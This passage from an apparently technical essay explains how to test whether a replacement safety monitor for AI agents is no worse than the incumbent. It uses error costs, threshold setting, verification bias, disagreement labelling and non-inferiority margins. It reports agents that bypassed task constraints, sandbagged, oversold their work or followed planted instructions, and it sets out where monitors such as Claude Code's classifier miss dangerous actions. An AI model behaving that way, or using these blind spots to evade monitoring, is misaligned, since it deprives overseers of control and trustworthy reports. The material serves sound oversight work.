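B has a lower weighted error total than the incumbent when 14c is more than 164, which means c above about 11.7, and a lower total than A when c is above 5.5. A has a lower total than the incumbent only when c is below about 0.67, so an operator would have to consider a false alarm worse than a miss to prefer A on these grounds. A might still be cheaper to run, and the operator can weigh that saving against its 18 additional misses. The operator doesn't need an exact value of c to choose B over the incumbent. It is enough to be sure that a miss is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

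These break-even points hold only for a log in which 2% of actions are dangerous. In general, the stricter of two monitors is worth its extra false alarms when c exceeds

(rise in false-alarm rate / rise in sensitivity) × (harmless cases / dangerous cases)

B's false-alarm rate is 1.67 percentage points higher than the incumbent's, and its sensitivity is 7 points higher. The test log has 49 harmless actions for every dangerous one, which makes the break-even c 11.7. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous in real traffic, the break-even c rises to about 239. An operator with a c of 50 would then choose B based on the test log, even though the incumbent would be the better choice for real traffic. Test logs often contain extra dangerous cases, so the operator should calculate the two rates on the log but weight them by the share of dangerous actions in real traffic.

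### Prices that rise with severity

If every miss carries the same weight, missing an unauthorised restart of a test server counts as much as missing a leak of customers' passwords. Elkan lets costs differ from case to case. In the credit-card example, the bank loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent transaction and earns 2% of the amount when it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 transaction if the chance is above about 2%.

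An operator could count a missed server restart as 5 false alarms (c = 5) and a missed password leak as 1,000 (c = 1,000). The monitor should flag a possible restart when its probability reaches 17%, and a possible leak at 0.1%. To compare two monitors, the operator multiplies each monitor's misses in each severity class by that class's value of c, sums the results, and adds the number of false alarms.

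Weighting each miss by its severity can reverse the decision about B. If every miss has a weight of 20, B's errors total 116 less than the incumbent's. But suppose the 15 dangerous actions B newly catches are all minor, with a c of 5, and the one it newly misses is a password leak, with a c of 1,000. The new catches reduce B's total by 75, while the new miss adds 1,000 and the additional false alarms add 164, so B's total is 1,089 higher than the incumbent's. Reference labels therefore need to record how severe each dangerous case is.

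Severity and probability are also easy to confuse. A monitor that scores how bad an action would be, as the models in Apollo Research's comparison did, may give a 9 to a catastrophe that probably isn't happening. Elkan's rule needs both quantities, so an operator could have the monitor estimate each separately and check both against labelled cases.

### Capping one error without naming a price

Some operators will refuse to say how many false alarms they would accept to catch one leaked password, or will be unable to agree on a number. Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, describe the same difficulty in diagnosing tumours, where nobody can say objectively how much worse it is to miss a malignant tumour than to flag a benign one. Neyman–Pearson classification avoids the question by capping one error rate and minimising the other.

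An operator can cap either the false alarm rate or the miss rate. Scott and Nowak suggest that the operator of a network intrusion detector cap false alarms so that the number of flagged events matches what the staff can examine. An operator more worried about misses could cap those at 10% and choose, among the monitors that meet the cap, the one with the fewest false alarms. The operator also needs to watch the uncapped rate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms alone puts no limit on misses.

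A cap also doesn't depend on how common dangerous cases are, which is useful when most dangerous test cases are synthetic. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which the class with the more serious errors is half as common as the other. The threshold that minimises total errors misclassifies 25.7% of that class, while a threshold with a 5% cap misclassifies 5%.

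Keeping the error rate under the cap on a test set isn't enough, because the true rate may be higher. In a simulation by Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, thresholds that just met a 5% cap on a sample of 1,000 cases had a true error rate below 5% only about half the time. Their remedy is to leave a safety margin, which the operator of a monitor could do as follows:

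1. Set aside n dangerous cases that nobody used to choose the model or write its instructions.
2. Have the monitor score them and sort the scores.
3. Find the largest number of misses, m, for which a monitor with a true miss rate exactly at the cap would have at most a 5% chance of missing m or fewer.
4. Set the threshold so that the monitor misses no more than m of the n cases.

With a cap of α, the chance in the third step is

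Σ (from i = 0 to m) C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. With 200 dangerous cases and a cap of 10%, the chance is 3.2% for 12 misses and 5.7% for 13, so the monitor may miss at most 12. Successor B misses 16, or 8%, which looks safely below the cap but doesn't establish it with 95% confidence. The operator would have to lower B's threshold until it missed no more than 12, do the same for the incumbent and A, and then compare their false alarms. With too few dangerous cases, no threshold is good enough. A 5% cap at 95% confidence needs at least 59 cases, and the monitor must catch every one of them.

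Tong and colleagues extend the method to ranked severities by capping errors on the most serious class first and then on the next. The guarantee depends on future dangerous cases resembling the ones set aside, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make them different.

Setting a cap on the miss rate still involves a judgement about how bad misses are, even though nobody has to state how many false alarms a miss is worth. A cap also makes small differences near the limit decisive. With a 10% cap, a monitor that misses 10.1% fails even if it would raise thousands fewer false alarms than one that passes by missing 9.9%.

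### A new threshold for each successor

Whether the operator uses a price or a cap, each candidate needs its own threshold before the comparison. B's figures come from a single threshold, which may suit the incumbent better. Suppose that raising B's threshold by one point removes 130 false alarms but adds 5 misses, leaving 230 false alarms and 21 misses. At a c of 10, B's total cost falls from 520 to 440, below the incumbent's 496, so an operator who kept the old threshold would have rejected a better monitor.

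*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how to set such thresholds with a method called risk control. The monitor takes any model's running score of how safe an output is and raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers use labelled cases to calculate a cautious upper estimate of the false-alarm rate at each possible threshold, then choose the most sensitive one whose estimate stays within the target. The same procedure can cap the rate of misses.

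Setting each scorer's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate makes very different scorers comparable. One experiment compared two ways to detect wrong solutions to maths problems, using either a separate checking model or the confidence of the model that wrote the solution. A shared threshold would be meaningless because the two scores have different scales. With each threshold set for a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions and the confidence score caught about half. Two monitors that both score severity from 1 to 10 also need separately set thresholds, since GPT-5.5 gave one production run a 7 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a 5.

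A carefully set threshold can still fail on new cases. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested activation probes on agents that had read planted malicious instructions. Two monitors with thresholds set for at most 10% false alarms had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases, probably because those cases differed from the ones used to set the thresholds. Another probe ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones 92% of the time, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it flagged none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Good overall ranking therefore doesn't show that a monitor works at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept.

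Gao also warns that the false alarm rate depends on what counts as one false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of harmless ten-step sessions. An operator whose reviewers open whole sessions should measure false alarms per session.

### What the second stage costs in Claude Code

Anthropic has published enough figures to work out the trade-off between misses and false alarms for the classifier that replaces approval prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a classifier with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same information again and reasons before deciding.

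The second stage removes most false alarms but also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The counts below assume that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. This rate is illustrative and does not come from Anthropic.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Share of dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| **False alarms per million actions** | **84,915** | **3,996** |
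| **Misses per million actions** | **66** | **170** |

The second stage prevents 80,919 false alarms and adds 104 misses. That is one added miss for every 778 false alarms prevented, so the stage is worth having only if c is below about 780. This limit would fall to about 77 if one action in 100 were dangerous, and rise to about 7,800 if one in 10,000 were.

The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, but the miss rates come from only 52 real dangerous ones. The additional misses are about five of those 52 cases. (A miss rate of 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.) With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 22 percentage points, so the break-even c could be anywhere from about 2,000 down to 370. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company, the miss rate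 rose from 1.8% to 5.7%, for a break-even c of about 2,100. But leaks are also among the most serious harms, so missing one should count for more too. By August, Anthropic had put them in a category that the classifier is designed never to approve.

A false alarm in auto mode does little harm at first. The agent is told that the classifier blocked the action and usually finds another way, so 780 false alarms might do less harm than one deleted database. But after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. With the first stage alone, a session of harmless actions would reach 20 blocks after about 235 classified actions on average, compared with 5,000 for both stages. Users who rely on auto mode for long tasks would often have to approve actions by hand again.

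Without a false-alarm rate for the strengthened classifier of August, outsiders can't repeat this calculation for it.

### False alarms as a safety cost

People become less careful when they have to approve many harmless actions. In Anthropic's experiment, hired testers rejected the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well however long the session was.

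Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. This suggests that people can review carefully when there is something worth reading, though plans also give users more to disagree with.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to auto mode.

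These figures concern prompts that appear for most risky-looking actions, safe or not. A monitor that flags 2% to 4% of actions interrupts people much less often, and a professional reviewer may stay alert for longer than a tester. But most of the flagged actions can still be harmless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in 25 of the incumbent's flags and one in 41 of B's are for dangerous actions.

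A small amount of fatigue would cancel B's advantage. B catches 184 dangerous actions and the incumbent 170, but a catch prevents harm only if someone acts on it. If reviewers now respond correctly to 95% of the dangerous actions flagged to them, and B's extra flags reduce that to below 88%, they will stop fewer dangerous actions with B than with the incumbent. B also loses its advantage if more than about 8% of users switch it off because of its false alarms, assuming their agents are as likely as others to do something dangerous.

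Each additional flag can make reviewers less careful with the others, and a fixed cost per false alarm doesn't capture that effect. An operator can deal with it by capping flags at the number reviewers can read properly, then using the cost ratio to choose among the monitors that stay within the cap. If the reviewers can handle 450 flags from the invented log, B's 544 are too many. With the higher threshold, B would send 409, and at a c of 20 its errors would cost 650, compared with the incumbent's 796.

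## Collecting test cases and deciding which verdicts were right

To calculate a cost or set a cap, the operator needs test cases with reference labels. Real dangerous actions are rare, and the way the operator finds them can favour one monitor over the other.

### Sources of test cases

Logged traffic is the best source of harmless cases, because it consists of the routine work the monitor will keep checking after the switch. The operator should pick sessions at random and run both monitors on all of them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for coding agents that oversold their work or weakened oversight of it. It warns against comparing its figures for different models, because each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions.

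A random sample of traffic will contain few dangerous actions, so the operator also needs past incidents. These are realistic, but they include only what someone noticed. The 52 real dangerous actions that Anthropic used to test Claude Code's classifier came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Past incidents can also favour the current model, because the operator may have rewritten that model's instructions after each one.

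Even a deliberate search finds few natural cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) to test monitors. The dataset contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. METR looked for unusual scores and for words such as "cheating", and found 103 runs in which an agent had bypassed or ignored a task's constraints without being told to. It found no severe natural cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

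METR therefore instructed models to sandbag or sabotage their tasks, which produced another 1,505 runs. The misconduct in these runs was often obvious, and agents often wrote that the user had told them to do it. METR had another model delete such remarks. It also had the reasoning from ordinary runs edited in the same way, since a monitor might otherwise have scored well just by recognising edited text.

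Inserting a failure into a real session, as Apollo Research did, keeps the rest of the session realistic. Apollo also filtered out implausible sessions, such as those where the editing agent had added the result of a command that the coding agent never ran. But the mix of failures reflected what Apollo chose to insert. Only 45 of the 2,904 sessions had the highest severity, because catastrophic failures are hard to insert plausibly.

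Artificial cases can also be too clear-cut. Claude Code's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of the real dangerous actions. The two sets covered different harms, so realism may not explain the whole gap. But in most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger and wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Medical researchers call the problem of overly clear-cut cases spectrum bias. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to include people whose condition is easier to judge than in ordinary practice.

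Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, produces harder cases, but these don't give a realistic miss rate either. Anthropic cautions that the 7% miss rate of its strengthened classifier comes from attacks more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. If the red team attacks the incumbent and keeps only the attacks that succeed, the incumbent will catch none of them, and any successor that catches even one will look better. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes a similar problem in its searches for misbehaviour, where the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models the researchers were working with.

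An operator can avoid this by developing the attacks against a monitor that uses a third model, neither the incumbent nor the successor. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test coding agents, similarly refined its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reported results only for other models.

The operator should report results separately for each source, because pooling can hide a high miss rate on a small set of cases. Anthropic found a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions. If it had pooled these with its 1,000 synthetic ones, the combined miss rate would have been about 6%.

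### Why the incumbent's flags make a biased test set

The easiest test set to build consists of the actions the incumbent flagged, because people have already reviewed them. In the invented example, this set would contain 366 actions, 170 dangerous and 196 harmless.

| | Incumbent | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Only the incumbent's 366 flags** | | | |
| Dangerous actions caught (of 170) | 170 | 150 | 169 |
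| False alarms (of 196) | 196 | 176 | 136 |
| **All 10,000 actions** | | | |
| Dangerous actions caught (of 200) | 170 | 152 | 184 |
| False alarms (of 9,800) | 196 | 184 | 360 |

If the test set contains only actions the incumbent flagged, the incumbent's sensitivity is 100%, because the 30 dangerous actions it missed aren't in the set. No successor can score higher. The set also leaves out B's 15 gained catches and 224 new false alarms, since the incumbent didn't flag those actions. B therefore appears to catch slightly fewer dangerous actions than the incumbent and raise far fewer false alarms, when it actually catches more and raises more false alarms.

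Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 how to correct for it, using assumptions about how doctors choose which patients get the definitive test.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the same proportions hold for the patients without a biopsy, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer in total, and the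 scan detects only 57% of cancers.

The same bias affects the comparison of Claude Code's approval modes, in which serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval than in auto mode. Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, so the figures leave out any harm those systems missed.

### Reviewing a random sample of cleared cases

The remedy is to have people review some of the cases that the monitor cleared. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* recommends a random sample. Suppose the operator in the example draws 1,000 of the 9,634 actions that the incumbent cleared, and reviewers find 3 dangerous ones. The estimated number of misses is

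3 / 1,000 × 9,634 ≈ 29

The incumbent's estimated sensitivity is then 170 / (170 + 29), or about 85%, which is close to the true figure.

This estimate is unbiased enough to be useful but very imprecise. Finding 3 dangerous actions in 1,000 is compatible with a sensitivity from about 67% to 97%. The sample also has an almost 4% chance of containing none of the 30 missed actions, in which case the operator would estimate a sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers warn about this imprecision. In their example, the corrected sensitivity would have risen from 77% to 87% if biopsies had found one cancer instead of two among the patients with normal scans.

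The sample must also be random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot and colleagues, 2011) explains that estimates become biased if doctors decide whom to verify using information about the patient beyond the test result. An operator who reviews cleared sessions only after users complain would have this problem, because complaints are more likely when something has gone wrong.

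The operator can divide the log into four groups: cases flagged by both monitors, by only the incumbent, by only the successor, and by neither. Reviewers label a random sample from each group, and the operator scales up the results to the full group. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this kind of correction for up to three screening tests. In the example, labelling all 239 actions that only the successor flagged would reveal 15 of the incumbent's 30 misses. The other 15 are among the 9,395 actions that neither monitor flagged, which reviewers can check only by random sampling.

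Reviewers have to examine cleared cases as carefully as flagged ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look better on both. METR presumed that 8,229 of its runs were harmless without reading each one, and it estimates that 6% of those labels, or about 490, are wrong. That is almost five times the number of natural cheating runs it found. METR therefore measured its monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

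### Why a comparison needs labels only where the monitors disagree

Reviewers who only need to know which monitor is better can skip every case on which the two agree. Both monitors are right or both are wrong on those cases, so they don't affect the comparison. Labelling the 300 verdicts that B changed would reveal its 14 additional catches and 164 additional false alarms, without labelling the other 9,700.

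Sensitivity takes more information, because the operator has to know how many dangerous cases there are in total:

new sensitivity = old sensitivity + (gained catches − lost catches) / dangerous cases

For B, this gives 85% + 14 / 200, or 92%. If the operator wrongly assumed that the log held only 150 dangerous actions, the result would be 94%. An error in the old sensitivity would change the result by the same amount.

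Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, used this method at Medtronic, a medical device company, when updating a model that detects irregular heartbeats. The old and new models disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. Using these labels, along with the old model's performance and the share of positive cases from an earlier study, they estimated that the new model had a sensitivity of 99.1% and a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. On a separate set of 1,372 fully labelled recordings, its sensitivity was 99.1% and its false-alarm rate was 11.1%.

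The old model's false-alarm rate on the second set was 18.6%, well below the 27.3% that Musgrove and colleagues had assumed. The second set came from different patients, and the researchers warn that such assumptions can go out of date as patients or labelling practices change. An operator who relies on the sensitivity measured when the current monitor was launched takes the same risk, because the agents being monitored have changed since then.

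Some popular scores, including F1, can't be used to rank two monitors when only their disagreements are labelled. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten cases, where two classifiers disagree on three and only those three are labelled. Depending on the labels of the other seven, the first classifier's F1 is either higher than the second's (0.20 against 0) or lower (0.80 against 0.86). In tests on 3,200 pairs of classifiers, each with 500 cases, labelling the disagreements took about 55 labels on average. Settling the F1 ranking exactly took about 121 in total, even with the most efficient of the three labelling orders tested. Ranking by a weighted count of misses and false alarms avoids this extra labelling.

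### DISCERN, a protocol for labelling disagreements

*Pay Only for Disagreement*, published in September 2026 by Vishnu Bindu Balachandran, turns this idea into a procedure called DISCERN. It measures loss, which is the cost of a verdict given the correct label, and asks whether the successor's average loss is higher than the incumbent's. Since cases with the same verdict add nothing to the difference,

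difference in average loss = disagreement rate × average difference in loss on disagreements

With a cost ratio of 20, B's 300 changed verdicts lower the total cost by 116, or about 0.39 each. Multiplying by the 3% disagreement rate gives a cost reduction of 0.0116 per case. The same calculation for A gives a cost increase of 0.0348 per case.

The operator first sets a tolerance, which is the largest rise in average loss it will accept. DISCERN then has two tiers:

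1. **No labels.** Both monitors run on unlabelled traffic, and the operator calculates a cautious upper estimate of the disagreement rate. If this estimate multiplied by the largest possible cost of one error is below the tolerance, the successor passes.
2. **Sampled disagreements.** Otherwise, people label a random selection of the disagreements. Each labelled case counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a case with a one-in-two chance counts twice. The successor passes once the upper limit of the estimated difference falls below the tolerance, and fails once the lower limit rises above zero.

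The limits come from a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the operator checks the results. With an ordinary confidence interval, an operator who kept checking and stopped at the first favourable result would approve too many bad successors.

In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran tested DISCERN by replaying data for hundreds of pairs of old and new models. With a tolerance of 1%, 56% of the 1,672 audits of acceptable updates needed no labels. For the 163 audits in which the models disagreed on more than 1% of cases, the median number of labels needed was 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case until the same kind of interval was conclusive. DISCERN detected 651 of 660 deliberately introduced declines of at least two percentage points and raised no alarms in 2,406 tests of updates that were no worse than the old model.

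Those tests used ordinary classification of text, documents and images, including with small language models, and they counted all errors alike. A safety monitor is harder to certify because one kind of error does far more harm. DISCERN allows errors to have unequal weights, which can also vary with severity if the label records it. But the first tier has to allow for the possibility that every changed verdict could be the most heavily weighted error. Suppose a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms and the operator tolerates a rise in loss of 0.02 per case, equivalent to ten extra misses in 10,000 cases. The disagreement rate must then be below 0.02 / 20, or 0.1%. A changes 0.5% of verdicts and B 3.0%, so both need labels. If the worst miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, the limit falls to one changed verdict in 50,000.

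The second tier also needs more labels, since the number required grows roughly with the square of the weight given to the most serious error. The operator can use the labels better by choosing more of the cases where a serious error is possible. Only loosened verdicts can be lost catches, so reviewers could label all 61 of B's loosened verdicts and a random half of its 239 tightened ones, for about 180 labels.

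DISCERN's guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The loss depends only on the verdict and the reference label.** A loss that also used the severity score could differ between two monitors that gave the same verdict.
- **The operator decides whether to label a case before anyone knows the outcome.** The decision can depend on the monitors' verdicts or on another model's suspicions. It can't depend on a user's complaint that something went wrong.
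- **Traffic stays much the same during the test.** When Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of different traffic, the 95% intervals missed the true average in 16% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced this to about 6.5%.
- **An average is enough.** An overall pass can hide a decline in one category of harm. The operator can test each category separately, but has to divide the permitted chance of error among them.

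The labels also have to be right, which no confidence sequence can ensure.

### Deciding who was right

Reviewers should not know which monitor flagged a case or see either monitor's score or explanation. A reviewer who knows that the trusted incumbent flagged an action may look harder for a reason to call it dangerous. Including cases on which the monitors agreed also helps, because reviewers who see only disagreements know that exactly one monitor flagged each case. The operator can also use these cases for its random sample of cleared actions.

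Reviewers may need to see more than the monitor does. Claude Code's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands, partly so that the agent's explanations can't influence the verdict. A reviewer who also sees the results of those commands can check whether the agent deleted its own files or someone else's. The reviewers' instructions should settle foreseeable disputes, such as whether a failed attempt counts as dangerous. METR counts failed attempts, because models may try to sandbag (deliberately underperform) before they can do it well.

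A single reviewer's mistakes can distort the result when dangerous cases are rare. If one reviewer wrongly calls 5% of harmless actions dangerous, about 11 of B's 224 new false alarms will be counted as gained catches, alongside the 15 real ones. If three reviewers label each case and make such mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong on fewer than 2 of the 224. But all three may misjudge the same ambiguous case. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, three people familiar with coding agents independently labelled 200 runs, and the majority decided. They were instructed to judge only what was in the log and to assume nothing about actions outside it.

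Some cases will remain unresolved, and the operator should decide in advance what to do with them. Dropping them can bias the result. Begg and McNeil (1988) list the omission of uninterpretable results among the biases in studies of radiological tests. It is safer to calculate the result twice, counting the unresolved cases first as dangerous and then as harmless. Suppose a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, and reviewers can't agree on 10 of the 15 catches B gained over the incumbent. If all 10 are dangerous, B's totals don't change and it is still the better monitor. If all 10 are harmless, B has only 4 more catches and 174 more false alarms, and the incumbent is better. Because the decision depends on these cases, a more senior reviewer should settle them, still without knowing which monitor flagged them.

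Operators may want to use a language model to label the cases, as Apollo Research did for its reference scores. This is risky if the model is related to either monitor. Claude models make many of the same errors, so a Claude model that settled disagreements between a Claude incumbent and a GPT successor would probably favour the incumbent too often. A model from a third company reduces this risk, but it can still make some of the same mistakes as both monitors.

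People can check a sample of the model's labels. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which presents a method for detecting coding agents that cheat on tests, reports a similar check on its dataset of 173,561 coding attempts. Reviewers who couldn't see the existing labels, and had some help from a language model, agreed with them on 97.0% of 305 attempts. An operator should separately check the labels on cases where the old and new monitors disagree, since these are usually the hardest and many of their labels could be wrong even if overall agreement is high.

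### Keeping cases back for the final decision

The operator will use some cases to adjust the successor's instructions and threshold. Results on those cases will then overstate how well the successor performs, so the final decision needs a separate set that nobody has used for tuning. Ideally, someone other than the operator keeps that set, as Apollo did with the attacks it used to retest Claude Code's classifier.

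The tuning set and the final test set should contain different incidents and tasks. If versions of the same password theft appear in both, the successor may pass the final test only because its developers tuned it on near copies. METR divides its data by task, and has published 7,179 runs on 169 tasks while holding back the runs on the other 234.

If the successor fails on the held-back cases and the operator revises its instructions in response, those cases have become tuning cases, and the next attempt needs new held-back cases. Musgrove and colleagues note that regulations often make it impractical to reuse a validation set for a later version of a medical model. An operator therefore has to keep collecting and labelling cases between replacements.

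## Testing that the successor is not worse by more than a set margin

A measured difference between two monitors is partly due to chance. On another 200 dangerous actions, Successor B might have gained 10 or 20 catches instead of 15, so the operator has to decide how strong the evidence must be before a successor takes over. Medical researchers face the same decision when a new drug may replace an established one. They use a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that the new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

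### Why regulators accept drugs that are no better

Many drug trials test whether a new drug works better than a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. But when an effective treatment already prevents deaths or permanent injury, giving some patients a placebo would be unethical. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the alternative, in which one group of patients gets the new drug and another gets the established one. The new drug doesn't have to be more effective, as long as it isn't materially worse at treating the disease. It may be worth having because it causes fewer side effects.

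An operator may have good reason to accept a successor that catches no more than the incumbent. The successor may cost a fifth as much to run, or the provider may be about to retire the old model. Requiring every successor to be significantly better would rule out such replacements even when they do no harm.

### The successor has to prove itself

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher gives up only if the data would be very unlikely under it. In an ordinary comparison, the null hypothesis is that the two monitors are equally good. A non-inferiority test reverses this and starts from the assumption that the successor is unacceptable. If d is the successor's sensitivity minus the incumbent's, and M is the margin, the two hypotheses are:

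- null hypothesis: d ≤ −M (the successor is worse by M or more)
- alternative: d > −M (the successor is worse by less than M, or is better)

The operator calculates a cautious low estimate of d, called the lower confidence bound, and the successor passes if this bound is above −M. With a 95% bound, a successor that is really worse by M or more will pass at most about 5% of the time.

The reversal matters most when data are scarce. Suppose the operator had only 20 dangerous actions, and Successor A missed two that the incumbent caught and caught none that the incumbent missed. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, because two changes go in the same direction half the time by chance. But the same data are compatible with a fall in sensitivity of more than 20 percentage points. A would therefore pass the ordinary test for lack of evidence that it is worse, but fail a non-inferiority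 test, which requires evidence that any loss is within the margin.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how much the two rules can differ. In their example, an update lowers a model's score by 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points, and the estimate of the drop has a standard error (its typical random error) of 10 points. A rule that blocks the update only when the data prove that the drop exceeds the tolerance would release it 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

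Medical researchers have made this mistake in print. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, discusses a trial that compared chemical and heat-based methods of disinfecting soft contact lenses. Both methods worked for 43 of 44 patients, and only the heat-based one worked for the other patient. The original analysis found no significant difference and concluded that the methods were equivalent. Tango rejects that reasoning, although a proper test with a 10-point margin did narrowly support the conclusion. The chemical method could have been worse by as much as 9.6 points.

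### Choosing the margin

The FDA bases the margin on how much better the established drug is than a placebo. One of its examples is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had found that streptokinase, the established drug, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, or by at least 2.1 on a cautious estimate. A new drug that was worse than streptokinase by 2.1 points might be no better than a placebo, so 2.1 points was the upper limit for the margin, which the FDA calls M1. Regulators also wanted any new drug to keep at least half of the benefit, which gave a working margin, M2, of 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's, and the FDA approved the drug.

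For a monitor, the equivalent of a placebo is no monitor, which catches nothing. The incumbent catches 170 of 200 dangerous actions, so its effect is 85 percentage points, or at least 79 on a cautious estimate. If a successor had to preserve only half of the cautious estimate, the margin would be about 39 points, and the operator could install a monitor that misses more than half of all dangerous actions.

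The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that an established treatment's large effect doesn't by itself justify a margin that gives up a large part of it. The margin has to be justified by what the loss would mean for patients. Antibiotics have large effects, yet the FDA notes that their trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 percentage points, far less than half the effect. For a monitor, a 5-point margin means tolerating a loss of just under 10 catches per 200 dangerous actions. The operator should be able to justify that loss to the people whom the additional misses would harm.

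The two regulators differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with an important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency doesn't accept widening the margin at the planning stage for assumed advantages, and prefers to weigh advantages after the trial has demonstrated them. It also objects to choosing a margin just because a trial of affordable size could meet it. The stricter view seems better suited to monitors, because although an operator may know in advance that a successor is cheaper, the operator keeps the savings while other people may suffer from the missed attacks.

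A margin in percentage points can become too generous as monitors improve. If the incumbent caught 98% of dangerous actions, a 5-point margin would allow the miss rate to more than triple, from 2% to almost 7%. The FDA faced a similar problem when death rates after heart attacks fell, and it switched to relative margins for later clot-dissolving drugs. The makers of tenecteplase had to show that it increased deaths by less than 14% compared with an existing drug, and their trial ruled out an increase of more than 10.4%. An operator could likewise require that misses rise by less than a third, which equals a 5-point margin for an incumbent that misses 15% of dangerous actions.

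### Whether the old effect still holds and the test can show a difference

A drug trial without a placebo group can't measure how much the established drug helps. Researchers must assume that it works as well as it did in earlier trials, which the FDA calls the constancy assumption. The agency's guidance gives the example of ACE inhibitors, which reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to older medicines. Patients now also take newer medicines, so the benefit of adding an ACE inhibitor may have changed.

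The operator of a monitor can use the reference labels to measure how many dangerous actions the incumbent catches on the test log, rather than assuming it. But comparing the successor with the incumbent doesn't show whether the incumbent is still good enough. If agents have changed so much that the incumbent now catches only 50% of dangerous actions, a successor that catches just over 45% could pass a test with a margin of 5 percentage points. The operator therefore also needs to set a minimum sensitivity that doesn't depend on the incumbent.

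The other assumption is that the trial could have detected a difference between the treatments if there was one. Both regulators call this ability assay sensitivity. Careless work tends to make treatments look alike, which hides a drug's benefit in an ordinary trial and makes it fail, but lets a new drug pass a non-inferiority trial.

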